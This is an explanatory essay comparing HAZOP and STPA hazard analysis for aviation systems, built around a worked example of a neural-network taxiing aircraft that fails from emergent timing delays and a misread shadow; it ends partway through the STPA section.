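# HAZOP and STPA compared for finding emergent and learned-component failures in aviation

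## Hazard analysis in aviation, emergent behaviour and learned components

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm. A hazard is a system state that, in some worst-case surroundings, leads to a loss such as an injury or a destroyed aircraft. An aircraft rolling towards the edge of a runway is a hazard even if the ground beyond is level grass, because at another airport there may be a ditch. Once engineers know the hazards and their causes, they can change the design, crew procedures or conditions of use.

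In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each part of a design could depart from what its designers intended. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the commands that people and machines give and ask when each command would be unsafe. The choice between the methods matters most for two kinds of aviation failure that can occur without anything breaking. Parts that each work as specified can combine to cause harm, and a component whose behaviour comes from training data can give a wrong answer.

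### How civil aviation assesses safety

Engineers usually assess the safety of a new civil aircraft using the process in *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), an Aerospace Recommended Practice (ARP) from the engineering standards body SAE International. The safety work has to fit into the development of the aircraft and its systems, which a companion document, ARP4754B, covers. Neither document is law, and SAE acknowledges that other processes may be equally effective.

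The process starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), early in design, when the aircraft is still defined mostly by the functions it must perform. Experts take each function, such as steering on the ground, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it or performed it wrongly in each phase of operation. They record the answers in a table and grade each by severity, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. According to *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, this table gives later work its high-level safety requirements and the hazards to study more closely, and the severity grades determine how rigorously engineers must verify each function. If the FHA is poor, an aircraft can therefore pass every test even though the requirements it was tested against are wrong.

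In the next step, the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), engineers examine how the proposed architecture could cause each failure condition in the FHA table. They then derive requirements, for instance that two sensors must not share a power supply. A preliminary aircraft safety assessment does the same for the whole aircraft. Once the system exists, engineers use the system safety assessment (SSA) to check whether it meets those requirements. Their methods include fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which starts with each way a part can fail and traces the effects.

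In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets probability limits according to severity grade. A "catastrophic" condition, which would kill several people, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. For a "hazardous" condition, which may kill or seriously injure a few people or leave the crew unable to cope, the limit is on the order of one in ten million per flight hour.

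Runway excursions are an example of this grading. *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024) is a paper by the Certification Authorities for Transport Airplanes (CATA), a joint body of the American, European, Brazilian and Canadian regulators. It defines an excursion as beginning when any landing gear first leaves the runway or taxiway. It also describes an FAA policy that grades an uncontrolled excursion as catastrophic at around 30 knots or faster and as hazardous below that, unless the manufacturer can justify another grade.

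These practices developed around component failure. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component "no longer functions as intended", and reserves "error" for mistakes by crews, maintenance staff and developers. Its guidance also covers more than broken parts. A failure condition may result from errors as well as failures, analysts should consider each function together with related ones, and several minor conditions may combine into a hazardous one. According to the FAA, an advisory group warned in 1998 that techniques suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones.

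The process lacks a procedure for finding such interactions. Mbaye and colleagues point out that ARP4761A prescribes the columns of the FHA table and gives examples, but offers very little guidance on how to identify functions or account for interactions inside and outside the system. They argue that increasingly autonomous aircraft need an FHA that also covers hazards caused by disturbances without any failure. Their reason is that the regulator treats a pilot's misjudgement of the weather as a matter of pilot qualification, but when software judges the weather, its misjudgement becomes a matter of design.

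### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and that nobody can predict by examining any one part alone. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, give the example of London's Millennium Footbridge. Its steel was sound, but it had to close because its designers had not anticipated the sideways forces that a crowd walking normally would produce.

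Kaloudi and Li sort such behaviour into four types, which they take from a 2005 classification by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm. The types differ in feedback, that is, in whether the behaviour of the whole acts back on the parts. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, also rates how predictable each one is:

- Simple emergence has no feedback from the whole to the parts. The timekeeping of a clock is an example, since no single gear keeps time. Fromm rates it as predictable.
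- Weak emergence includes such feedback. In a traffic jam, each driver slows because of the jam and so helps to sustain it. It is predictable in principle, though not in every detail.
- Multiple emergence has many feedback loops on different time scales, often with parts that learn or adapt. Fromm calls it chaotic or not predictable.
- Strong emergence produces a new level of organisation that nobody can reduce to its elements, and is unpredictable even in principle.

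*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on these divisions. It treats multiple emergence less as a separate kind than as an acknowledgement that real systems contain several kinds at once. For hazard analysis, the useful boundary is the one Kaloudi and Li draw after weak emergence. They limit their study to simple and weak emergence because analysts can study these and, at least in principle, predict them. Any method that relies on foresight would fail to predict strong emergence, so strong emergence gives no basis for choosing between HAZOP and STPA.

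Emergent failures differ from component failures most clearly in how they are repaired. Replacing a stuck valve fixes the problem. In an emergent failure, every part passes its own test, so replacing one with another of the same design doesn't help. Engineers have to change something that belongs to no single part, such as the time one part allows another or an assumption one team made about another team's limits. The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as when a small component failure sets off a damaging interaction among working parts.

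### Learned components

A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data and not from written rules. To build one that locates an aircraft on a runway, engineers collect camera images, label each with the aircraft's true position, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million of these numbers. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller, with a control law that engineers wrote, turns those estimates into steering commands.

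Such a network can fail even when nothing is broken, partly because it has no complete written specification. Engineers can require the estimate to be accurate to within a metre, but they cannot specify the correct distance for every possible image, which is why they need the network. Reviewers can compare conventional code with its requirements line by line, but they cannot do this with the network's two million trained numbers.

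Engineers can at least state the conditions a system is designed for, such as light, weather and runway type. These conditions are called its operational design domain. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an operating context of this sort for automated taxiing: 25 knots, low visibility, a wet runway, dusk and no crosswind. Stating the conditions limits what the network is exposed to, but does not establish how it behaves within them.

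Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, for the same taxiing task, that the training set is finite while light, weather and camera imperfections vary endlessly. The shift can occur even when the aircraft stays within its operational design domain. For example, if the domain covers all daylight hours but the engineers collected images only in the morning, ordinary afternoon light is within the domain but missing from the training data.

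The network may also give no warning that its answer is wrong. Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, but the score comes from the same training as the answer, so on an unfamiliar image the network can give a wrong answer with a high score.

The best example of a failure caused by training data is TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it in a flight simulator over more than 4,000 runs with random times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Performance was poor in the early morning and at a runway intersection, and it fluctuated on clear afternoons even though the images were bright. The researchers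 noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon. When they turned off shadow rendering, the fluctuations disappeared.

When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every counterexample they had found became a success, so the fault lay in the network's estimates and not in the controller. They then retrained the network on more varied images, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. Performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. With the best retrained version, the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though it still handled the intersection badly. Because only the data had changed, the original training data are the most likely cause of the failures.

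Runway markings, like shadows, can mislead a taxiing network. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. With a patch over the marking, the aircraft taxied successfully. These results come from simulator tests of experimental networks under deliberately broad conditions, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate the accident rate of an aircraft in service. The results do show that ordinary scenery is enough to cause this kind of failure.

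### A taxiing aircraft with two test failures

The following example is invented and loosely modelled on TaxiNet. A neural network uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's offset from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers to bring that offset to zero. A separate runtime monitor checks the network's estimate and confidence score during operation, and raises an alarm if the estimated offset exceeds 3 m or the confidence drops. The pilot can take over at any time, but relies on the alarm to know when. The hazard is an offset of more than 7 m, beyond which a wheel may leave the pavement.

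| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Taxi speed | 10 m/s (about 19 knots) |
| Heading error | 5 degrees |
| Offset allowed before the alarm | 3 m |
| Monitor delay | 2 s |
| Pilot reaction time | 3 s |
| Offset limit | 7 m |

Test failure A is emergent. The network's estimates are accurate. The aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centreline, and the controller corrects gently, as its specification permits, so for a rough calculation the angle stays constant over the next few seconds. The aircraft drifts sideways at 10 × sin 5° = 0.87 m/s. It passes the 3 m mark, the monitor takes 2 s to raise the alarm, and the pilot takes 3 s to act:

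3 m + 0.87 m/s × (2 s + 3 s) = 7.4 m

Each of the three figures meets its own limit, but together they put the aircraft 0.4 m past the point where the hazard begins. At 9 m/s the same delays give 6.9 m, as does a total delay of 4.5 s at the original speed.

In Fromm's terms this is simple emergence, since the calculation runs one way from the parts to the total, and anyone who thinks to add the figures will find the problem. The test is deliberately easy. The FAA already expects a warning to come while the crew can still prevent the outcome, and expects analysts to consider a delayed response, so a careful team has good reason to add them up. The risk is that a different team is responsible for each of the three figures and no team is responsible for the total. Probability targets are little help here. At 19 knots the FAA's policy would grade an excursion as hazardous, with a target of one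 in ten million flight hours, but there is no failure rate to compare with that target because the overshoot happens whenever the same speed and angle recur.

Test failure B originates in the learned component. A shadow lies on the runway parallel to the centreline. The network misidentifies the shadow as the centreline and reports, with high confidence, an offset that is wrong by 4 m. The controller steers the estimated offset to zero, which leaves the aircraft 4 m from the true centreline. The monitor receives an offset of zero and a high confidence score, so it raises no alert. If the aircraft drifts further to the same side, the estimate reaches 3 m only when the true offset is 7 m, and the five-second delay starts only then.

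The camera is clean and the computer runs correctly, so replacing either would give the same answer. The pilot might notice through the windscreen that the aircraft is off the line, but nothing in the design ensures this. Retraining on images with such shadows might well fix the fault, as retraining fixed TaxiNet's errors with time of day, but someone would have to anticipate the shadows before an aircraft encountered them.

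## How HAZOP works and what it can find

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s to check designs for new plants. In 1963 a team of three met three days a week for four months to study the design of a plant for making phenol. They first looked for alternatives to each part of the design, and later asked instead how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. Other industries then took up the method, including nuclear power, food processing and transport. It now has an international standard, IEC 61882, whose second edition appeared in 2016.

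### The procedure

HAZOP is a team exercise. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes a typical team of about six people for a new chemical plant. The designers explain their design. The engineers who will install the plant, the operators and the maintenance staff ask whether the design will work in practice. At least one independent expert brings experience from elsewhere. A leader, or facilitator, runs the meetings, and a recorder writes down the conclusions.

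The team meets when the design is detailed enough to examine but still open to change. It divides the drawings into nodes, which are the parts, functions or flows that it examines one at a time. In a chemical plant the nodes are usually sections of pipe. For each node, the team takes these steps:

1. Agree on what the designers intend the node to do.
2. List its attributes, such as flow rate, pressure and temperature.
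3. Combine each attribute with each guide word to suggest deviations. For example, MORE and "pressure" suggest that the pressure is too high.
4. Look for possible causes of each deviation.
5. Work out the consequences, taking account of operating conditions and of any safeguards already in the design.
6. If a deviation has a plausible cause and the safeguards do not prevent harm, agree on a change and on who will make it. Otherwise, record why the design is acceptable.

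Pumfrey lists seven guide words for chemical plants:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention happens | No flow |
| MORE | Too much of a quantity | Pressure too high |
| LESS | Too little of a quantity | Temperature too low |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Water in the oil |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient missing from a mixture |
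| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Backward flow |
| OTHER THAN | Something different happens | The plant is in start-up or maintenance |

In one of Pumfrey's examples, a pipe carries hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank and on to a reactor. Under "no flow", the team finds that the storage could run out or the pump could fail. Either would starve the reactor, so the team recommends a low-level alarm on the settling tank. Under "more flow", it finds that someone could mistakenly open a bypass around the control valve and overfill the tank, so it recommends a high-level alarm and a procedure for locking the bypass. The guide words are the same for every pipe, but the team needs to know the plant to think of the bypass.

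The recorder enters all this in a worksheet, with one row per deviation. Some teams used to record only the hazardous deviations, but most now record every deviation they discuss, so that later readers can check why the team dismissed some of them. A HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings.

### From pipes to data

ICI also checked the computers that controlled its plants, using Computer HAZOP (CHAZOP), which was really a checklist that engineers compiled from the company's records of incidents and accidents. From 1988, ICI applied it to every new programmable controller on its sites. The questions covered topics such as power supply and control of the code, and Pumfrey considers them too general for analysing how a particular computer system could cause harm.

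In the 1990s, researchers outside ICI tried a closer adaptation, in which data passing between parts of a computer system took the place of fluid in a pipe. Pumfrey's version is Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). It has five guide words:

- OMISSION: the information never arrives.
- COMMISSION: information arrives when nobody needs it.
- EARLY: it arrives too soon.
- LATE: it arrives too late.
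- VALUE: it is wrong.

Analysts start with the system's outputs and work back towards its inputs. When they reach an internal flow, they can describe its effects in terms of output deviations they have already studied.

In an early trial with British Aerospace, Pumfrey led a team of five that analysed an aircraft subsystem for testing, configuration and maintenance data. The team finished only seven data flows in two days, partly because many flows were so interdependent that they were hard to analyse separately. Discussions of a single deviation sometimes extended to the training of ground crew. The team did confirm a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described. Pumfrey concluded that full team meetings suit high-level designs, while one or two analysts can handle the details.

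In a later trial at British Aerospace Airbus, an engineer applied SHARD to a partly completed design and found a problem that the project's own team discovered only when it tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this single discovery distorts the comparison, and that SHARD otherwise costs a similar amount to existing methods.

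SHARD is still in use. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied it together with STPA to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed or premature actions and from people misunderstanding the robot's state, with no component failure. This is encouraging for finding emergent failures with guide words, but the result covers both methods together, so it can't be attributed to SHARD alone.

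### A worksheet for the taxiing aircraft

In the taxi example, the most useful node is the offset estimate, which passes from the neural network to the controller and the runtime monitor. It is meant to give both of them the aircraft's current distance from the centreline, and which side it is on, in time to act. Five of the guide words below come from the chemical-plant list, which has no word for timing, so LATE is taken from SHARD.

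| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No estimate arrives | Camera failure or broken data link | Controller holds its last steering command and the aircraft drifts | None stated: the monitor checks only offset and confidence | Raise the alarm when an estimate is missing |
| MORE | Estimate is larger than the true offset | Camera height differs from the height in training | Controller steers too sharply and the aircraft weaves | Alarm comes early | Test the controller with exaggerated estimates |
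| LESS | Estimate is smaller than the true offset | Same as for MORE | Controller steers too gently and the alarm comes late | Pilot's view through the windscreen | Give the monitor a second source of position |
| REVERSE | Estimate puts the aircraft on the wrong side | Network and controller use opposite signs for left and right | Controller steers away from the centreline | Alarm at 3 m | Test the signs and check the alarm margin for faster drift |
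| LATE | Estimate describes an earlier position | Overloaded computer | Controller and monitor react late | None stated | Time-stamp estimates and reject old ones |
| OTHER THAN | Estimate gives the distance from something other than the centreline | Network mistakes another line for the centreline | Controller follows the wrong line and the monitor raises no alarm | Pilot's view through the windscreen | Give the monitor a second source of position and test with misleading lines |

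Even this short worksheet exposes weaknesses in the design. For example, the LESS row shows that the controller and the monitor depend on the same estimate. If the network reports half the true offset, the estimate reaches the 3 m alarm threshold only when the aircraft is 6 m from the centreline. At the example's drift of 0.87 m/s, the aircraft passes the 7 m limit about 1.1 seconds later, but the monitor and the pilot together need five seconds to respond.

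### Test failure A

In test failure A, permitted drift and delays add up to an offset of 7.4 m. No row in the worksheet leads directly to this failure, because the estimate is accurate and arrives on time. Examining another node may not help. For the alarm, LATE means later than the specified 2 seconds, but the aircraft overshoots even when the alarm meets its specification.

An alert team could still find the problem under LATE. Suppose it asks what would happen if the alarm came one second later than specified. The total delay would be six seconds, and the aircraft would be 8.2 m from the centreline when the pilot acted. The extra second accounts for only 0.87 m of that, so someone may notice that the aircraft would pass 7 m even if the alarm came on time.

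SHARD's definition of LATE applies more directly because it includes being late relative to another event, in this case the aircraft reaching the 7 m limit. The aircraft drifts from 3 m to 7 m in about 4.6 seconds, but the monitor and the pilot need five seconds.

For either calculation, someone must combine the separate teams' figures. A mixed HAZOP team helps, since the monitor's designer and a pilot can be in the same room. The procedure also helps, because the team must consider other contributing factors when it works out a deviation's consequences. Still, the guide word only prompts the team to ask about lateness, and the team must decide which delays to add.

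A HAZOP team also considers deviations one at a time, so it can easily miss harm that requires two together. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) identified 18 deviations in the control of a dam's spillway gate. They then considered an attacker who could cause several at once, and found that the usual safeguards might not stop the combined effects. They argue that traditional HAZOP treats causes as accidental and independent.

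The same problem can arise without an attacker if one condition causes several deviations. In the taxi example, low sun could both mislead the network and dazzle the pilot. The OTHER THAN row lists the pilot's view as the only existing safeguard, so the team would be relying on one that could fail under the same conditions as the network.

### Test failure B

HAZOP works better on test failure B, in which the network mistakes a shadow for the centreline and its estimate is wrong by 4 m. The estimate deviates from its intended purpose, so the guide word OTHER THAN leads the team directly to the failure. LESS can also lead them to it, since the estimate is smaller than the true offset. The team does not need to understand how the network works to ask what would happen if its estimate were wrong.

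Guide words do not help the team work out when a neural network's output will be wrong. Pumfrey says that a deviation suggested by a guide word needs further attention only if analysts find a credible cause for it. This works well for valves because engineers know how valves fail. For a neural network, "the network makes a mistake" is always a credible cause, but it is too vague to help the team choose which conditions to test. The team has to think of those conditions itself, such as a shadow running parallel to the centreline.

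One solution is to combine each guide word with descriptions of the surroundings. Hawkins's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes this approach for self-driving vehicles, but notes that there is little guidance on how to include such scenarios and that choosing the right level of detail is still an open problem. The number of rows also grows quickly. With four kinds of light, three runway surfaces and two kinds of marking, the six guide words would produce 144 rows for this flow alone. Even a row for "afternoon sun" might be too general, because whether a shadow lies parallel to the centreline depends on the runway's direction and the time of year.

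The team can improve the design without identifying the shadow. If the monitor compared the network's estimate with a sufficiently accurate position from a source other than the camera, it could detect a 4 m error whatever caused it. HAZOP can therefore lead to a good safeguard against a learned component's errors even when the team cannot predict them. It is much less useful for deciding which training images to collect or which conditions to exclude from the operational design domain.

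### How large the analysis becomes

A study of cars gives an idea of the size of a HAZOP for a complete steering system. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, analysed a generic system that keeps a car in its lane, for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They applied seven guide words to 24 functions, such as detecting lane markings and working out how much to steer:

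| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Combinations of guide word and function (7 × 24) | 168 |
| Malfunctions recorded | 153 |
| Malfunctions that could lead to a hazard | 113 |
| Different vehicle-level hazards | 5 |

Some of the 168 combinations of function and guide word suggested no malfunction and others suggested more than one, so the total of 153 malfunctions does not mean that the analysts discarded 15 combinations. The seven guide words produced ten malfunctions for the function that detects the road surroundings and four for the function that activates the system. The function that calculates the steering correction had seven malfunctions, including a correction that was too large, too small, intermittent or in the wrong direction, and all seven could lead to a hazard.

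A team can work through 153 malfunctions one at a time. Checking every pair would mean 11,628 cases and would still miss failures like A, in which no part malfunctions. Becker and colleagues also caution that their list is not exhaustive, since it depends on how the analysts define the functions and interpret the guide words.

The study covered only malfunctions in the electronics, so we can infer little about learned components from its count. Becker and colleagues deliberately left out perception failures and poor lighting, the conditions behind test failure B, and acknowledge that these need a separate analysis. NHTSA later published a report on such hazards, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020). Hawkins also observes that the 2018 HAZOP focused more on component malfunctions than on the behaviour of the whole vehicle. That focus reflects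 the scope and nodes the analysts chose, and a HAZOP team can choose others.

### When the intended behaviour is unsafe

The most serious objection to HAZOP is that teams look for departures from the design intent and so assume that the intended behaviour is safe. For example, test failure A involves no departure from the specification, so a team that looks only for such departures would miss it.

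A simple response is to check the intended behaviour before using any guide words. SHARD has a separate step for this, unlike Pumfrey's chemical-plant procedure. Analysts compare each flow's intended behaviour with the system's overall purpose and safety requirements because, Pumfrey writes, the specification "may itself be faulty".

This check would catch many mistakes, but it might not catch test failure A if analysts examine one flow at a time. On its own, the monitor's 2-second delay lets the aircraft drift only from 3 m to 4.7 m, well inside the limit. The problem appears only when analysts add the pilot's reaction time to that delay.

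HAZOP teams can also choose their own guide words. The 2001 edition of IEC 61882 suggests 11 and allows teams to adapt them, and Hawkins advises creating new ones where necessary. A team could add AT LIMIT and ask what happens when every part has the maximum error or delay that its specification permits. That question would lead directly to test failure A. But a team can also leave out a word it needs. None of the seven guide words in the lane-centering study covers a function that acts too late.

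Teams can also take a function of the whole system as a node, such as "keep the aircraft within 7 m of the centreline". With the guideword NO, the deviation is that the aircraft goes more than 7 m from the centreline. This covers test failure A, even though each component meets its specification. The team would still have to look for causes beyond broken parts. Hawkins recommends this for self-driving vehicles, and lists mistakes in the specification and problems between the vehicle and its driver as possible causes.

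For aircraft, a HAZOP of whole-system functions would resemble the functional hazard assessment that manufacturers already carry out. Pumfrey notes that the prompts in the basic form of that assessment correspond closely to HAZOP's guide words. HAZOP has more guide words than the assessment has prompts, which could help a team think of more deviations, but it does not add a procedure for tracing how the controller, monitor and pilot affect one another.

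HAZOP can therefore find unsafe intended behaviour, and the objection is too strong if it means otherwise. It is a fair criticism of the usual procedure, because finding such behaviour depends on which nodes and guide words the team selects, and the procedure gives little help in selecting them. Better selections would help less with test failure B, where the team already has the right row and lacks only the knowledge that a shadow can mislead the network.

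## How STPA works and what it can find

STPA analysts look for unsafe commands, including commands that follow the design exactly. STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, introduced STAMP in 2004, according to *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

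### Safety as a control problem

Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of events, each leading directly to the next. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, and the tank bursts. Engineers prevent such accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between the events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this approach assumes that parts work independently, behave the same way alone as in the whole system, and have no feedback loops, and that analysts can study their interactions one pair at a time. These assumptions often don't hold for modern aircraft with a lot of software.

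In STAMP, safety depends on controllers keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organisation. It gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about the process it controls. It also has a process model, which is its representation of the current state of that process. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, for example because a part breaks or because a command suits the state in the process model but not the actual state.

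In 1993, an Airbus A320 crashed in Warsaw after its software failed to recognise that it had landed. The designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software checked for signs of a landing. Slides by Thomas (2018) give these as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed on one side first in a crosswind and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so the software's process model remained "in the air". The wheel brakes stayed off for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9 seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 m along a 2,800 m runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons. *An STPA Primer* (2013) makes the general point that perfectly reliable software is still unsafe if its requirements specify unsafe behaviour.

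Pilots have process models too. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson explains a 2012 accident in Moscow using the process models of both the pilots and the software. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the software of a Tupolev Tu-204 blocked reverse thrust because its process model indicated that the aircraft was still in the air. The pilots believed reverse thrust was working as usual, so they raised engine power to stop sooner. The extra power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment.

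### The four steps

STAMP is a model of accidents, and STPA is the procedure that applies it to a design. The *STPA Handbook* divides STPA into four steps.

In the first step, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injuries or damage to the aircraft, and list the hazards that could lead to them. For each hazard, they state the whole system, the unsafe condition and the related losses. They would list "aircraft leaves the runway" but not "brake failure", which is only a cause and would narrow the search too early. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards. Analysts then reverse each one to get a constraint, for example that the aircraft must stay on the runway.

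Hazards stay at this level even when the system contains a neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers an aircraft with a neural-network controller and an in-flight safeguard. The hazards it lists concern the aircraft, such as loss of control or flying too close to other aircraft. The first three are based on earlier STPA studies, and a fourth on requirements for a system that automatically keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The list of hazards therefore depends partly on what analysts have learned from earlier work.

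In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, control actions, feedback and controlled processes. Controllers with more authority are higher up, control actions point down and feedback points up. The arrows show what information can pass, without assuming that anyone sends or obeys it. Analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. If a brake controller must release the brakes briefly during a skid, its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, so it needs feedback such as wheel speed.

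The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. Analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it when it is unsafe, or gives it in the wrong amount or direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long. This applies only to control actions that last for some time.

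Each unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. One example is "the automatic brake system (source) provides (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal take-off (context)", which is linked to the hazard of slowing down too late in the take-off. The context matters because braking is unsafe in some situations and essential in others. It must describe the actual situation, and analysts consider mistaken beliefs about that situation only at the next step. They keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. They then turn each unsafe control action into a requirement, such as "the automatic brake system must not brake during a normal take-off".

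In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how the harm could happen. Some scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe control action. It might break down, follow a flawed rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller or have a wrong process model. If the process model is wrong, analysts must find out why. The feedback might be wrong, arrive late or fail to arrive, the controller might misinterpret it, or the design might not provide it. Other scenarios explain why a safe control action would not work, for example because the wheels slide on a wet runway. Leveson and Thomas warn against just listing causes such as "sensor failure", because a list does not show how causes combine.

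### The control structure of the taxiing aircraft

In the taxi example, the losses are injury and aircraft damage, and the hazard is that the aircraft is more than 7 m from the centreline.

The control structure has the pilot at the top, the steering controller below, and the moving aircraft at the bottom. The steering controller gives steering commands. The pilot's main control action is takeover, which lasts from when the pilot takes the steering until the pilot hands it back. The steering controller receives the estimated offset as feedback, and the pilot has the monitor's alarm and the view through the windscreen.

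The neural network, the least predictable component, does not appear separately in this first diagram because it gives no commands. It is part of a feedback arrow instead, because the camera and network together act as a sensor, and Leveson and Thomas usually leave sensors out until the fourth step.

The table gives one unsafe control action in each category for steering and for takeover. All eight could lead to the 7 m hazard. "TBD" means "to be determined", Leveson and Thomas's placeholder for times not yet worked out.

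| Category | Steering command | Pilot takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Controller does not give a correcting command when the aircraft is drifting away from the centreline | Pilot does not take over when the controller is steering the aircraft away from the centreline |
| Given | Controller gives a command to steer away from the centreline when the aircraft is on it | Pilot takes over when the controller is steering correctly and glare hides the centreline from the pilot |
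| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Controller gives a correcting command more than TBD seconds after the aircraft starts to drift | Pilot takes over more than TBD seconds after the aircraft drifts past 3 m |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Controller keeps applying a correcting command after the aircraft has returned to the centreline | Pilot hands back the steering when the network is mistaking another line for the centreline |

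The takeover column shows that using a safeguard can be unsafe. A pilot dazzled by low sun may do worse than the automation, and a pilot who returns steering to the automation too soon brings back the original problem.

### Two loss scenarios

The first scenario explains why the controller might not correct a drift. It starts with the broken data link that HAZOP found under the guide word NO. The controller's process model still has the last offset, which was close to zero, so the controller makes no correction. The monitor's alarm stays silent when it has nothing to check, and the pilot takes that silence to mean that all is well. The remedy is the same as in the HAZOP worksheet.

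The second scenario explains why the pilot might hand back the steering too soon. At the edge of a long shadow, the network's confidence drops, the alarm sounds and the pilot takes over. A few seconds later, the network mistakes the shadow for the centreline, its confidence rises and the alarm stops. The pilot concludes that the automation is working again and hands back the steering, and the controller steers towards the shadow. The pilot's process model is wrong because the design gives the pilot no feedback on where the network places the centreline. Engineers could display that line over the camera image, or require an independent position check before the pilot can hand back control.

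The HAZOP worksheet does not include this second scenario because it covers only the offset estimate. A HAZOP team could find it by making takeover a node and asking what happens if the takeover ends early. STPA analysts routinely ask that question because they must consider the duration of every continuous control action.

### Test failure A

STPA leads to test failure A, the overshoot to 7.4 m, more directly than HAZOP does. STPA requires analysts to consider a late takeover, and they judge a takeover to be late if it leads to the hazard, even though the monitor and the pilot both meet their specifications.

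The analysts still have to replace "TBD" with a number, in this case the 4.6 seconds the aircraft takes to drift from the alarm threshold to the 7 m limit. In the fourth step, they look for reasons the takeover might come later than that. The monitor's delay and the pilot's reaction time lie on the same path through the control structure, so analysts would naturally add them and see that the total is too long.

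STPA does not supply these figures, and its rules do not require anyone to add them up. If the analysts leave "TBD" in place and give each team a separate requirement to act promptly, the analysis can miss failure A. The control structure also cannot show that the aircraft will overshoot, because it is not a simulation. This may explain why ICAO credits STPA with modelling nonlinear behaviour in one part of its guidance but lists the "dynamic, non-linear behaviours of complex systems" among the things STPA does not address in another. The diagram shows where the feedback loops are, but engineers need calculations or simulations to find out how the loops behave over time.

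In the fourth step, analysts may also find that the original calculation was too optimistic. They must ask why a safe control action might not work, and one reason is that the aircraft takes time to respond. The figure of 7.4 m assumes that the drift stops as soon as the pilot acts, but the aircraft would drift further while it turned. In a different context, with a heading error of 10 degrees instead of 5, the aircraft would drift at 1.7 m/s and the pilot would have only 2.3 seconds.

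### Test failure B

Test failure B, the misread shadow, corresponds to the table entry for a command to steer away from the centreline when the aircraft is on it. Analysts trace the cause to the controller's process model, which is wrong because the network's estimate is wrong. The monitor uses the same estimate, so the remedy, as with HAZOP, is a second source of position.

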